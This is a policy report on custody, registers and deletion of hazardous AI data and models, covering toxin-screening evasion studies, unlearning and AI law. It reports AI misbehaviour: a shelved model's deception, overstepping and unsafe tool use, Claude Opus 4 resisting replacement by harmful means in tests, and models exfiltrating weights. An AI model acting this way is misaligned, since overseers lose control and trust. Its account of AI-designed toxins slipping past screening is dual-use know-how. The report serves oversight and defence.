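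In 2023 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, asked his colleague Bruce Wittmann whether AI could rewrite a toxin so that it kept its shape but evaded screening software. Wittmann used freely available design tools to produce thousands of variants of the poison ricin. Two large DNA suppliers, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies, ran the variants through their screening systems, which failed to detect them, according to Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project*.

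The screening companies soon had a fix for ricin, but it might not have worked for other poisons. The team therefore chose 72 proteins (62 toxins and 10 viral proteins) and generated between a few hundred and a couple of thousand variants of each. Wittmann put the total at around 70,000 in a Microsoft podcast in October 2025, the month *Science* published the study. Four developers of screening software ran the sequences through their tools before and after patching the software.

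The researchers used computer predictions to judge which variants might work, scoring each on how reliable its predicted shape seemed and how closely it matched the original protein. Screening tools most needed to catch the variants that scored well on both. Before they were patched, the tools differed widely in how many of these variants they flagged, and some flagged hardly any. AIChE's *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025) reports that the tools missed hundreds of potentially dangerous sequences before the patch and only a few per cent afterwards. These rates are only as reliable as the shape predictions, because a protein with the right predicted shape may still do nothing in a cell.

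*The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Horvitz, 2026) describes a later, harder test of the four patched tools, using redesigned sequences cut into short pieces. Two of the tools reliably detected pieces as short as 50 nucleotides (the letters of DNA), which is better than the standard in the US government's screening framework. The other two improved after upgrades. Testers need a supply of redesigned toxins to do this work, which is a good reason to keep the data, and the same reason will apply to every new version of the software.

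### An outside custodian

The researchers got conflicting advice about publishing. At a workshop in October 2023, the biosecurity lead of the National Security Council told Horvitz he probably didn't want to distribute the paper, according to The Tech (2025), a student newspaper at MIT. Other experts urged full disclosure so that scientists could check the work and build better defences. The team held back some sensitive details when it submitted the paper to *Science*, but its reviewers asked for them.

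The compromise was to give the sensitive material to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit that shares it on request. Tessa Alexanian, IBBIS's technical lead, said on the podcast that the authors had sorted the material into three tiers. The first holds the redesigned protein sequences. The second also shows which sequences the screening tools caught, information that would spare an attacker some trial and error. The third holds the software that produced the sequences.

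Applicants give their identity, affiliation and intended use, and a committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request. People not affiliated with a recognised institution can still apply if they explain why. Alexanian said most applicants with a reason for wanting the data should be able to get it. IBBIS tells rejected applicants why it turned them down, and they can reply if they think it made a mistake. According to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, successful applicants sign an agreement with non-disclosure terms before they receive anything.

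Under the scheme, IBBIS can also declassify material when the risk subsides, and a trusted organisation would take over if IBBIS could not continue. Microsoft has given IBBIS an endowment to run the scheme in perpetuity. Without one, a custodian might run out of money and leave hazardous files with nobody responsible for them. In its announcement, Microsoft doesn't name a successor, say who decides that a risk has subsided, or mention a date for reviewing the data. Material could therefore stay restricted indefinitely because nobody has checked whether it still needs to be.

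Each request for data should leave an application, a decision and, if it succeeds, a signed agreement. An auditor could sample the people who received data and check that all three records exist for each of them. Records of refusals would also be useful, because a committee that never refuses anyone may not be reviewing requests carefully.

IBBIS is not entirely independent of the researchers, since Alexanian is a co-author of the study and Microsoft funds the scheme. This is less of a problem than it would be if IBBIS were approving the original experiment, because the committee decides whether other people may have the data, and neither Microsoft nor the researchers have an obvious interest in giving it to someone dangerous.

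A bigger problem is that the records at IBBIS cover only the copies it hands out. Microsoft made the sequences, and the screening developers received them for testing long before the scheme existed. Each needs to record any copies it still has in its own register. IBBIS also can't see what happens to a file after an approved user downloads it, so it knows only what the user said they would do with it. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) argues that controlling access is a foundation for overseeing how people use such tools. Such oversight works best when the tool stays on the custodian's computers, where the custodian can log each use.

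Wittmann built the method from public tools, so the restrictions don't prevent others from reproducing it. When deciding whom to tell, the team reasoned that anyone able to repeat the experiment within a few hours was already close enough to the problem to include. Alexanian said the team had also asked how much easier each piece of data would make an attack, compared with what was already public. Restricting the data therefore mainly slows an attacker down. That seems worthwhile, but it would not justify delaying better screening for years if the screening depended on the data.

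### A drug company's list of poisons

Fabio Urbina and colleagues at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, described a similar demonstration in chemistry in 2022. They normally used their AI model to find useful drugs and avoid toxic ones. For a conference on chemical and biological threats, they set it to favor toxicity instead. In under six hours it generated about 40,000 molecules that met their threshold, including some known nerve agents. They did not make any of the molecules, and many might have been harmless or impossible to produce.

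"Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery" says that the molecules generated in the study could easily be erased, but that the knowledge of how to recreate them could not. This leaves open whether the molecules were erased. An auditor would want a dated record of the deletion that also accounted for backups and any copies on researchers' laptops. The treaty limits on nerve agents would not help, because they are set by weight and cannot be applied to a list of molecules.

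The list of 40,000 molecules matters less than the model and toxicity data, which the company could use to produce another list the same afternoon. It could hardly delete those as well, because it needs them to avoid toxic drugs. A register that recorded only the list's deletion, however accurately, would therefore give false comfort. It should also list the model and record who may run it with the toxicity setting reversed.

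AI developers also keep their test questions, answer keys and the models' answers in-house. The documents they publish with each model reveal some of what they hold. OpenAI's account of gpt-oss mentions in-house biology material, and Anthropic's check of its Claude Opus 4.6 transcripts shows that it kept the model's answers at least until it re-examined them. But these documents mainly cover methods and scores. An auditor can learn from them that a test set exists, then has to ask the company who can open the answer key and how long it is kept.

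Developers also keep test questions secret to keep scores reliable. If the questions leak onto the internet, a later model may learn the answers in training and score higher than its ability warrants. A company may therefore guard a harmless test as closely as a dangerous one, so an auditor can't use the level of security to tell which files are hazardous.

Some parts of a test can also be much more dangerous than others. A question about why an experiment failed may be harmless by itself, while the answer could help somebody fix the experiment. A transcript from a capable helpful-only model might be worse than either, because the model may add advice the question's author never thought of. A single register entry for the whole test would hide these differences. Separate entries would let the company delete the transcripts after checking them and keep the questions for the next model.

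When an outside group writes the test questions, the contract should specify which side keeps them. The group could run the test itself and give the developer only the scores, which would leave fewer copies of the questions. But the developer would then find it harder to investigate a surprising result, and the group would need access to an unreleased model.

### Nuclear warning signs without the secrets

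The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the US Department of Energy, looks after the country's nuclear weapons. Its staff can recognize dangerous questions about nuclear weapons, but much of that knowledge is classified. In April 2024 they began trying to get weapons-related information out of Claude 3 Sonnet, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). Anthropic believed this was the first use of a leading AI model in a top secret environment.

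After a year of this testing, the agency gave Anthropic a list of signs that distinguish conversations about developing weapons from ordinary ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level that let Anthropic's staff read it. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier.

They then had to test the classifier. Anthropic did not want to share real conversations, and the agency could not share classified examples, so Anthropic used example prompts from the agency to generate artificial ones, more than 300 according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. It ran them through the classifier and sent the results to the agency, which checked them against the correct labels. Anthropic then refined the classifier and repeated the process.

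In August 2025 Anthropic reported that the classifier had caught 94.8 per cent of the harmful prompts and flagged no harmless ones. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) pointed out that the classifier had therefore labelled the other 5.2 per cent as benign. Overall, 96.2 per cent of its labels were correct.

The only errors were missed harmful prompts, which made up 5.2 per cent of the harmful prompts and 3.8 per cent of all prompts. About 73 per cent of the prompts were therefore harmful (3.8 divided by 5.2). If there were about 300 prompts in total, only around 80 were harmless. A classifier that wrongly flagged 2 per cent of harmless prompts would still have about a one in five chance of flagging none of those 80.

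Harmless conversations are far more common than dangerous ones in real use, so even a low false alarm rate can produce mostly false alarms. If 10 out of 100,000 conversations on nuclear subjects were attempts to develop a weapon, a classifier with a 2 per cent false alarm rate would flag about 2,000 innocent conversations along with 9 or 10 dangerous ones. When Anthropic tried the nuclear classifier on a share of Claude's real traffic, the false alarms included users who were only discussing news from the Middle East. A second program, which reviews several flagged conversations together, correctly classed these as harmless. The classifier also caught prompts from Anthropic's own testers, who hadn't known it was running.

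Another limit of the test is that Anthropic built the classifier from the agency's list of warning signs and tested it on prompts based on the agency's examples. The agency then checked the labels. A high score therefore shows that the classifier can recognise the kinds of question the agency thought of, but it is weaker evidence that the classifier can recognise questions asked in ways the agency did not expect.

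The arrangement does seem to have worked well as a way to avoid holding secrets, though. A thief who broke into Anthropic might find the warning signs, the artificial prompts and the classifier, but not the classified knowledge the agency had used to write the list. Anthropic still holds the conversations that the classifier flags. If Claude answered a dangerous question before anyone intervened, that answer is also hazardous data and belongs in the register.

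An auditor at Anthropic could check which version of the classifier was running, how much traffic it covered and what staff did about its alerts. The audit would need someone with a security clearance, or a statement from the agency, to judge whether the list contains the right warning signs. The agency's statement would not be fully independent, because the agency helped design the safeguard.

### Records, repeatability and delay

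The IBBIS arrangement leaves the best record of the three, because getting the data requires paperwork that someone outside the requester's team reviews. It is also the only one designed to let an outside scientist repeat the work. A chemist who wanted to check Urbina's result without the company's help would have to generate a new list of poisons, and a second dangerous list would then exist. Other AI developers may be able to build a nuclear classifier like Anthropic's, since Anthropic said it would share the approach through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. They would still need the agency's cooperation, which a university researcher would probably find hard to get.

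The IBBIS scheme took a long time to set up. By Wittmann's account, the main screening platforms had a fix within two weeks of the discovery, and the team had a paper within a month. The team then spent 18 months to two years working out what to publish and how. Most of that time went into inventing a procedure, much of which the next team should be able to copy. The delay did not hold up the first fix, but other scientists had to wait until late 2025 for much of the evidence. The nuclear classifier took about 16 months from the first tests to the announcement. Keeping data in-house involves no such wait, which is probably why it is the usual choice.

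Speed will matter more if researchers repeat these studies often. James Diggans of Twist Bioscience, another co-author, wants a study like Microsoft's every six months, because the AI tools used in Microsoft's were already two years old when the paper came out. Each repeat would produce another large set of redesigned toxins. The amount of hazardous data would keep growing unless the custodian also retired old sets, even if every request for the data followed the proper procedure.

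An outside custodian makes less sense for answer keys and transcripts that only the developer uses. Sending them to a custodian would create another copy, and staff would have to request the files whenever they tested a model. The developer could keep the files and adopt the custodian's procedure. Staff would apply in writing, someone outside their team would decide, and the register would name a person to take over the files if the team broke up. The register should also give each file a review date, which Microsoft's announcement of the IBBIS scheme does not mention.

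## Deleting a dangerous model and showing that it is gone

No developer appears to have announced that it destroyed a model because it was dangerous, so there is no public example of how a company would do this. Developers have announced several decisions to withhold, retire or lock away a model. OpenAI cancelled the October 2026 release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of how the model behaved in tests, but planned to build later models from the same base. Anthropic has promised to keep the weights of every model it releases.

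### Shelved, deactivated, retired

OpenAI was fairly open about why it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. In *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, Rai (2026) quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, who said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authority and for telling users what it had done. It also showed more deception than its predecessor and sometimes tried to use outside tools when that could be unsafe, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. According to *OpenAI отмени пускането на новия си модел GPT-6.1 Astra*, a summary of the Wall Street Journal's story by the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa, the model was better than earlier ones at writing and at complex tasks done without human help, and OpenAI will use the same base model for future GPT-6 models.

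Developers produce a base model in the first and usually most expensive stage of training, before they teach it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Keeping it makes commercial sense, especially if the faults Jain described came from later training. But a base model already has much of the finished model's knowledge and normally has no refusal training, so it might be useful to a skilled thief. Jain's reasons all concern release to users, so they don't show whether OpenAI's staff can still run the finished version or how long the company will keep it.

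The words companies use for these decisions can mislead. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had "deactivated" the unnamed internal model that took part in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had moved the model's checkpoints into restricted storage, but readers could easily think the model was gone. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026, the first model to go through its full retirement process, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, but kept it available. The Decoder's *Anthropic can't stop humanizing its AI models* describes this as an exception that Anthropic has not promised to repeat. An exemption register would have to record more plainly who can still run a model, where its weights are, and whether anyone has ordered their deletion.

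In November 2025, Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of all publicly released models, and of all models "deployed for significant internal use moving forward", for at least as long as the company exists (*Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, 2025). The announcement had no exception for a model that turned out to be dangerous, and it didn't define "significant". Under the promise, Anthropic could probably delete a helpful-only snapshot that a few testers used for a week, but probably not Mythos Preview, which staff used for six weeks before the company announced it. The promise doesn't mention the number of copies, so Anthropic could keep one copy of a dangerous model and delete all the others.

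### Orders to delete

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has forced several companies to delete models because the companies had obtained the training data unlawfully. The orders weren't based on any danger from the models, but they are the closest legal precedent.

The best known case concerns Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app called Ever. The FTC alleged that the company had misled customers about its use of face recognition and had kept the photos of people who closed their accounts. The FTC's final order, in May 2021, gave Everalbum 30 days to delete those photos and 90 days to delete any models or algorithms developed "in whole or in part" with biometric information from Ever's users. The company had to confirm each deletion to the FTC in a written statement sworn under penalty of perjury.

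The order also let the FTC demand further sworn reports and records. It did not require anyone from outside to search Everalbum's computers, and the FTC doesn't appear to have published a technical check of the deletion. A false statement could have been expensive, since each violation of such an order carried a penalty of more than $43,000 at the time. The penalty deters lying, but it doesn't help when an employee sincerely swears that everything is gone and has forgotten a backup stored in another building.

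Certificates of deletion can be unreliable. In 2015 Facebook discovered that a researcher, Aleksandr Kogan, had passed data on its users to the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. Both certified at Facebook's request that they had destroyed the data, but in March 2018 the New York Times reported that copies still existed. The FTC's 2019 order against Cambridge Analytica covered the data and any algorithms or equations derived from it, but by then the company had gone bankrupt.

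A 2023 order required the pharmacy chain Rite Aid to delete images from its face recognition system, along with the models built from them, and to tell third parties to delete what they had received. An AI developer that lends an unreleased model to an outside tester would likewise need to tell the tester to delete it.

An order to delete everything built "in whole or in part" with GPT-6.1 Astra's training data would cover the base model and any future GPT-6 models made from it, while an order that named only the finished model would cover neither. Whoever writes a deletion decision therefore has to specify which related models it covers. Related models include the base model, saved checkpoints, compressed versions, and other models trained on the dangerous model's answers.

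### Looking for the last copy

A model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte. That fits on a portable drive, and an ordinary one-gigabit connection can transfer it in a little over two hours. Storing each parameter in half a byte halves the file, usually with some loss of quality. An auditor who searched every disk for the original file's fingerprint would miss both the smaller version and any encrypted copy.

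A company cannot prove that a model is gone, because it would have to show that no copy exists anywhere, including in a former engineer's home. It can show what happened to the copies it knew about and collect evidence that others are unlikely to exist.

The quickest method is to destroy the encryption key. If the company only ever stored the weights in encrypted form, this makes every stored copy unreadable at once, including backups and stolen encrypted files, and nobody has to find the copies. A common standard, AES-256, has about 10^77 possible keys, far too many to try. The US standards agency NIST accepts the method but warns against relying on it when the data was on the drive before encryption began or when somebody may have backed up the key.

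The second warning matters because a key of this kind is only 32 bytes long, short enough to write on a card. The company must now show that nobody copied one line of text, rather than a terabyte of weights. Specialised hardware helps because it can keep the key from ever leaving the device and record when somebody destroys it. Amazon's key management service waits 7 to 30 days before deleting a key, so the register should give the date of the destruction as well as the date of the request. Destroying every copy of the key may still leave a usable model, because a computer has to decrypt the weights to run it, and anyone who copied them at that moment has a version that needs no key.

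Deleting a file in the ordinary way usually removes only the entry that says where the file is, and the contents stay until something else overwrites them. Deliberate overwriting works well on magnetic disks. Solid-state drives are harder to wipe because they shift data around internally and keep spare areas that the computer can't reach. In 2011, Michael Wei and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, found that none of the methods then used to erase single files from magnetic disks worked on solid-state drives. They also found that overwriting the whole drive twice usually worked, and that some manufacturers had implemented the drive's own erase command incorrectly. The safest course is to shred the drive and record its serial number, but this shows only that nothing remains on that drive. A developer that rents its machines from a cloud company may not know which drives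 held its files and has to rely on the provider's assurance that they were erased.

Logs are better evidence about copies that nobody listed. A complete access log lists every machine that read the weights, and an auditor can check each one. Backup logs show which older copies still exist and when they expire. Some companies make backups undeletable for a fixed period to protect them from ransomware, so a deletion might not finish until months after managers order it. However, an auditor can't tell from an access log whether an employee loaded a model to use it or to steal it.

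Traffic records can help with that, because weights are so large. If only 200 gigabytes left a data centre during the whole time it held a one-terabyte model, nobody can have sent the model out over the network, even in the half-byte version. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had begun to limit how fast data could leave the systems holding its weights, for much the same reason. The argument works best for a model that few people use. A popular public model may send out terabytes of ordinary answers, among which a thief could hide the weights a piece at a time. Traffic records also can't show whether someone carried the weights out on a physical drive.

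Witnessed deletion proves the least on its own, although it sounds the most convincing. A good witness would calculate the fingerprint of each file, compare it with the register, watch a member of staff delete the file, and then try to restore it from backup. This would show that the right files are gone, but not that nobody made another copy the day before. Witnessing is stronger evidence if someone other than the team deleting the model has compiled the list of files from the logs. Even a modest signed record would be more than the CIA had in 1975, when it could find nothing to confirm that its toxin had been destroyed.

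A developer that combines these methods could truthfully state, for example, that its logs showed 14 copies of the model, that it had deleted all 14 on given dates, that the key no longer existed, and that too little data had left the building to contain the model. An auditor can check each of these claims, but not the broader claim that the model no longer exists.

### Removing the capability and keeping the model

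A developer might prefer to remove only the dangerous knowledge or skill from a trained model and keep the rest working, which is called unlearning. If unlearning worked, a company could remove a model's knowledge of pathogens and still use the model to write code. An auditor would then have to decide whether to believe that the knowledge was gone.

*On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, a 2022 paper by Anvith Thudi and colleagues, shows why a model's weights can't prove which data it was trained on. A model learns in small steps, and each step depends on the average effect of a batch of examples. Suppose a toy model has a single weight that moves by the average of the numbers in each batch. A batch of 2 and 6 moves it by 4, and so does a batch of 3 and 5. A company that trained on 2 and 6 could hand over a log that listed 3 and 5, and no one could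 tell from the final weight that the log was false.

Thudi and colleagues did something similar with real neural networks. They found substitute batches that left out the supposedly forgotten example but produced almost the same training steps. They concluded that a claim of unlearning has to be about the procedure the company followed, which someone can audit.

Teodora Baluta and colleagues challenged part of this in 2023, in *Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent*. They proved that other data could not have produced exactly the same weights at the checkpoints they examined, including some that the earlier method would have counted as forgeable. The small errors in a forged version also grew as training continued, so an auditor who repeated the training precisely might catch a false log. But large training runs are hard to repeat exactly. The auditor would also need the original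 data and checkpoints, so the company would have to keep the dangerous material to prove that it had removed it.

The more important question is whether someone can restore a dangerous capability after it has been removed, and with most removal methods that has been easy. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Jakub Łucki and colleagues (2025) tested a leading method that disrupts a model's internal activity when it meets hazardous text. They recovered most of the hazardous capabilities by training the altered model on ten examples unrelated to the removed subject, which suggests the method had hidden the knowledge but left it largely intact. Zora Che and colleagues (2025) tested a wider range of methods in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* and found that attackers could undo the best of them within 16 steps of further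 training.

Models trained without the hazardous material are much better at resisting later attempts to teach it to them. Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) describes *Deep Ignorance*, a study in which researchers from the nonprofit laboratory EleutherAI and the UK's AI Security Institute filtered an open model's training data from the start. *Deep Ignorance* reports that the filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of training on 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of text related to biological threats, and that filtering caused no noticeable loss of other abilities. The models could still use dangerous information supplied to them, for example through a search tool. Filtering also can't remove knowledge from an existing model, so the developer has to train a new one.

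In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), Bruce Lee and colleagues proposed a compromise between ordinary unlearning and full retraining. They applied an ordinary unlearning method, damaged a copy of the model with random noise, and then trained the copy to imitate the unlearned model's answers. The copy learned the same behaviour but retained less of the knowledge that unlearning had only hidden. In small models, this was nearly as robust as retraining on filtered data and used 60 to 80 per cent as much computing. It would still be very expensive for a leading model.

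Unlearning also suits some dangers better than others. Facts about pathogens come from a fairly distinct body of text, which makes them easier to remove. Mythos Preview's hacking skill is closely tied to its general coding ability, so it would be hard to remove without making the model less useful for everyday work. The faults that OpenAI found in GPT-6.1 Astra were in its behavior, such as not asking permission often enough, and deleting knowledge would not fix them.

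If a developer claims to have removed a capability, it should publish how much retraining its testers used when they tried to restore it. Others can then compare a result such as "no recovery after 10,000 steps" with their own attempts. The register should also have separate entries for the altered model and the original, because unlearning creates a new file and leaves the old one in place.

### Reasons to keep a copy

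Developers can have decent reasons to keep even a dangerous model. After an incident, investigators may want to run the model again under different conditions, which they can't do with transcripts alone. A company that expects a lawsuit in the United States generally has to preserve relevant evidence, so its lawyers may forbid deleting the model. These reasons no longer apply once the investigation or lawsuit is over.

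Research on a model has no set end. Anthropic says in its commitments that there is still much to learn from past models, particularly by comparing them with newer ones. Published findings about a model are also very hard to check once it no longer exists. That is a weaker reason to keep a secret model that only its developer can study, because outside scientists couldn't repeat the work anyway.

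Anthropic also gives two more unusual reasons. The first is that models might have experiences or preferences that matter morally, a possibility it calls the most speculative of its concerns. The second is safety. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued against its own replacement. It strongly preferred ethical means but sometimes turned to harmful ones when the testers left it no ethical option. Anthropic hopes that models will behave better if they don't face permanent deletion. That may be right, but the company's announcement included no test of whether the promise changes models' behaviour. In a trial interview, Claude Sonnet 3.6 was broadly neutral about its upcoming retirement. It asked Anthropic to standardise the interviews and to give more support to users attached to particular models.

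The mathematician Haggstrom argues in *On model weight preservation* that Anthropic was wrong to promise to keep its models' weights, because it could plausibly face a situation in which it ought to break that promise. He imagines a model so dangerous that the company has to shut it down at once. Keeping the weights might then be reckless, because outsiders could steal them, or the model itself or a related one could smuggle them out. A reply posted with the piece proposes keeping such weights offline and isolated, as laboratories keep smallpox.

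Storing the model offline addresses much of the objection. None of the reasons for keeping a model requires it to be connected to the internet, and most require only one copy. But somebody has to bring the copy back online to use it, and somebody has to look after it if the company fails. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, welcomes the commitment but suggests that Anthropic arrange for others to take over weights that are still too dangerous to release, since its promise lasts only as long as the company does.

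A developer could also make sure that no single person is able to open the stored copy. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way of splitting a key in 1979. Suppose the key is the number 7. The company draws a sloping line that crosses the vertical axis at a height of 7 and rises by 3 with each step to the right. It gives one point on the line to each of three people, at heights of 10, 13 and 16. Any two of them can draw the line and read off the 7. One person alone has a single point, and lines through a single point can cross the axis at any height, so that person learns nothing. (Real systems use very large numbers and a form of arithmetic that gives no partial clues.)

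The head of security, a board member and an outside custodian could hold the three shares. Opening the copy would take two of them, so at least two people could tell an auditor when and why it was opened. Two of them could also destroy the model within minutes by destroying their shares, because the third share is useless alone. That would give Haggstrom's company its emergency exit, as long as no unencrypted copy was still on a server. Anthropic's promise, as it stood in November 2025, would not have allowed them to destroy a released model this way.

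## What the law exempts and what it requires on record

Neither the European Union's AI Act nor the three American state laws on advanced AI appear to require developers to list the dangerous models they keep or record who allowed each one. California does require the largest developers to send it confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally, and New York will do the same from January 2027. But officials can't tell from a summary whether the company left a model out.

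### The research exclusions in Europe

A developer could invoke two provisions of the AI Act for a model it never sells. Article 2(6) excludes models and systems that a developer builds and puts into service for "the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or into service.

A company can put a system into service without selling it. Kwon and Casper take this to happen when the company starts using the system for its own purposes. The testing exclusion would then cover a helpful-only model while researchers measured what it knew, but perhaps not once they used it to produce training data for a product. An outsider would see no sign of this change in use, because the model's files would be unchanged and on the same machines.

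*Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2026), a legal commentary, calls it an open question whether the Act covers internal deployment at all, and examines several ways it might. The company might count as a provider that puts a system into service or places it on the market. It might be a deployer established or located in the Union, or somebody in the Union might use the system's output. The last two possibilities matter most for American developers, which could keep a model in California and still have staff in Europe who work with its output.

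Much of the dispute depends on how strictly "sole purpose" is read. A company that tests a helpful-only model to decide what safeguards its next product needs is doing research, but it also has a commercial purpose. A loose reading would exempt much of an AI developer's in-house work, since a large share of its staff work on research and development. Kwon and Casper's narrow reading seems closer to the wording, but a developer can act on the loose reading until a court or regulator rules on the question.

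The Code of Practice for general-purpose models sets out measures that developers can sign up to as a way of complying with the Act. Under its safety chapter, developers write two main documents, a Safety and Security Framework describing their general approach to risk and a Model Report giving details of one model. Kwon and Casper note that a Model Report is due when the company places the model on the market, so the framework is the main document covering a purely internal model. The duty to report serious incidents applies throughout a model's life.

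Developers must also reassess a model when its capabilities change materially, but they decide what counts as material. Removing refusals may leave a model's abilities largely unchanged, so a developer could decide that no reassessment was required. The Code takes some account of internal use. Pistillo points out that it lists the ability to automate AI research among the sources of systemic risk, and developers would use that ability mostly in-house.

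The Act lets the European Commission demand documents about a general-purpose model and evaluate the model itself. No American state official can do as much under the AI laws described below. But the Commission's power applies only to models that the Act covers, and if a developer decides that a research exclusion applies, the Commission may never learn that the model exists.

### California and New York

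The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. That total includes the original training and any later changes, so a helpful-only version of such a model is also covered. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue have the heaviest duties.

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve the model helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. The definition covers risks from a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model. The word "storage" should cover shelved models, whose main danger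 is theft.

However, the quarterly summaries cover only assessments of risk from "internal use". A stored model that nobody uses still creates a risk that the law recognises, but the developer can plausibly leave it out of the summaries.

Large developers also have to publish a safety framework and follow it. It must describe how they protect unreleased weights from theft, how they manage the risks of internal use, and how they review their safeguards before they release a model or "use it extensively internally". Kwon and Casper note that the law doesn't define "extensively". Five people testing a helpful-only model for a month may not count as extensive use, even though one of them could do great harm with it.

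The summaries go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which must restrict them to staff with a specific need to know. According to Transformer, a single AI science adviser reviews them. Kwon and Casper point out that the office does not receive the underlying test data, and the law gives it no independent way to verify the summaries. According to a California Legislature analysis, the office will publish a yearly report from 2027, but this will contain anonymised information about safety incidents.

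Under SB 53's only record-keeping rule, a developer that redacts part of a document it must publish has to keep the full text for five years. The rule doesn't cover approvals, access lists or deletion records.

Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements are made in good faith and are reasonable in the circumstances. Suppose a company tells the state that it has assessed every internal model, but has forgotten an old helpful-only version. It would have a good defence if it had searched its storage properly, but more trouble showing that the statement was reasonable if it had never looked. The exception therefore gives companies a modest reason to run a completeness test.

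Employees might reveal what a summary leaves out. SB 53 protects employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law, and requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. But according to a California State Assembly committee paper, legislators removed contractors from the protections. This is unfortunate where unsafeguarded models are concerned, because contractors used one in Anthropic's bioweapons trial and an outside company ran the tests that went wrong in 2026.

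New York's law is very similar to California's. The governor signed it in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the frameworks that the two states require as identical. The wording differs slightly, because only the New York Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each subject. The laws differ more in enforcement.

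| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force | Now | From 1 January 2027 |
| Who receives the summaries | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Reporting less often than quarterly | The developer sets another reasonable schedule and informs the state | The state has to agree |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days after discovering it | 72 hours after concluding, or having good reason to believe, that it happened |
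| Highest penalty | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Whistleblower protection in the law | For employees | None |

New York will also require a disclosure statement, renewed at least every two years. It must name the developer, its main owners and three people who can answer officials' questions, but the law's list of contents doesn't include the developer's models. Universities in the state are exempt when they do academic research on AI. Companies get no such exemption, even for models they call research.

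### Checks by outsiders

The main criticism of these laws is that they set no minimum content. Thomas Woodside, a co-founder of the Secure AI Project, told Transformer that nothing requires a company's safety practices "to meet any minimum bar for quality". Three vague paragraphs about internal use might satisfy California's law. The law can also punish a company for breaking its own framework, which gives the company a reason to promise little.

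New York could fix part of this without new legislation. Transformer reports that the state's Department of Financial Services will have authority to issue regulations, which might specify what the summaries must contain. A short rule could require them to list the number of unsafeguarded models, who approved each one and when it is due for deletion. This information would still be relevant in ten years, whereas detailed rules on testing would go out of date quickly.

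Illinois has gone further on verification. Its SB 315, signed in 2026, requires compliance audits from January 2028. How useful these audits are for unsafeguarded models depends on what the developer chose to write in its safety plan. The auditor has no rule to test if the plan doesn't mention these models, but if it includes a commitment to keep a register with expiry dates, the auditor can ask for the register and look for expired entries. A developer could volunteer such a commitment to make its claims more credible.

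On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls and outside auditors. NDTV Profit reported in *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) that the accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable, although Trump called it "morally binding". In November, according to ITPro, OpenAI said its agreements with four outside evaluators supported its commitment under the accord to independent assessments of its safety controls. Those evaluators will have access to saved versions of models that neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act gives state officials a right to see. But OpenAI can end a voluntary arrangement, and an evaluator who looks at selected models may not learn what else the company has.

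A federal bill introduced in September 2025 would let regulators ask for code, data and model weights. Kwon and Casper note that regulators would first have to know which companies to investigate, and a company that uses its models only internally shows few outward signs.

### A helpful-only model kept for a year

Suppose a large developer with offices in California, New York and Illinois makes a helpful-only version of its main model on 1 January 2027. Staff test it until the end of March, then keep it in storage until December. The company never releases it.

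| Regime | What the developer would have to write | Who would read it | Who could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Nothing if an exclusion applies. Otherwise its general framework, and probably no Model Report | The European Commission | The Commission, if the Act covers the model |
| California | Its public framework, and a summary of any risk assessment for the months of use | The public for the framework, the emergency office for the summary | Nobody routinely, though the Attorney General can investigate |
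| New York | The same, and a disclosure statement about the company | The public for the framework, the new state office for the rest | Nobody routinely, though the Attorney General can sue |
| Illinois | Its own safety plan | Outside auditors, from 2028 | The same auditors, but not during 2027 |
| White House Accord | Nothing that anyone could enforce | Assessors the company appoints | The same assessors, as far as the company lets them |

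The company might mention the model once, in its summary for January to March, but only if it had assessed the model separately. California and New York ask for a summary of "any assessment" and let the company's framework determine when to do one. From April onwards, the model would probably no longer appear in the paperwork, although it could still be stolen.

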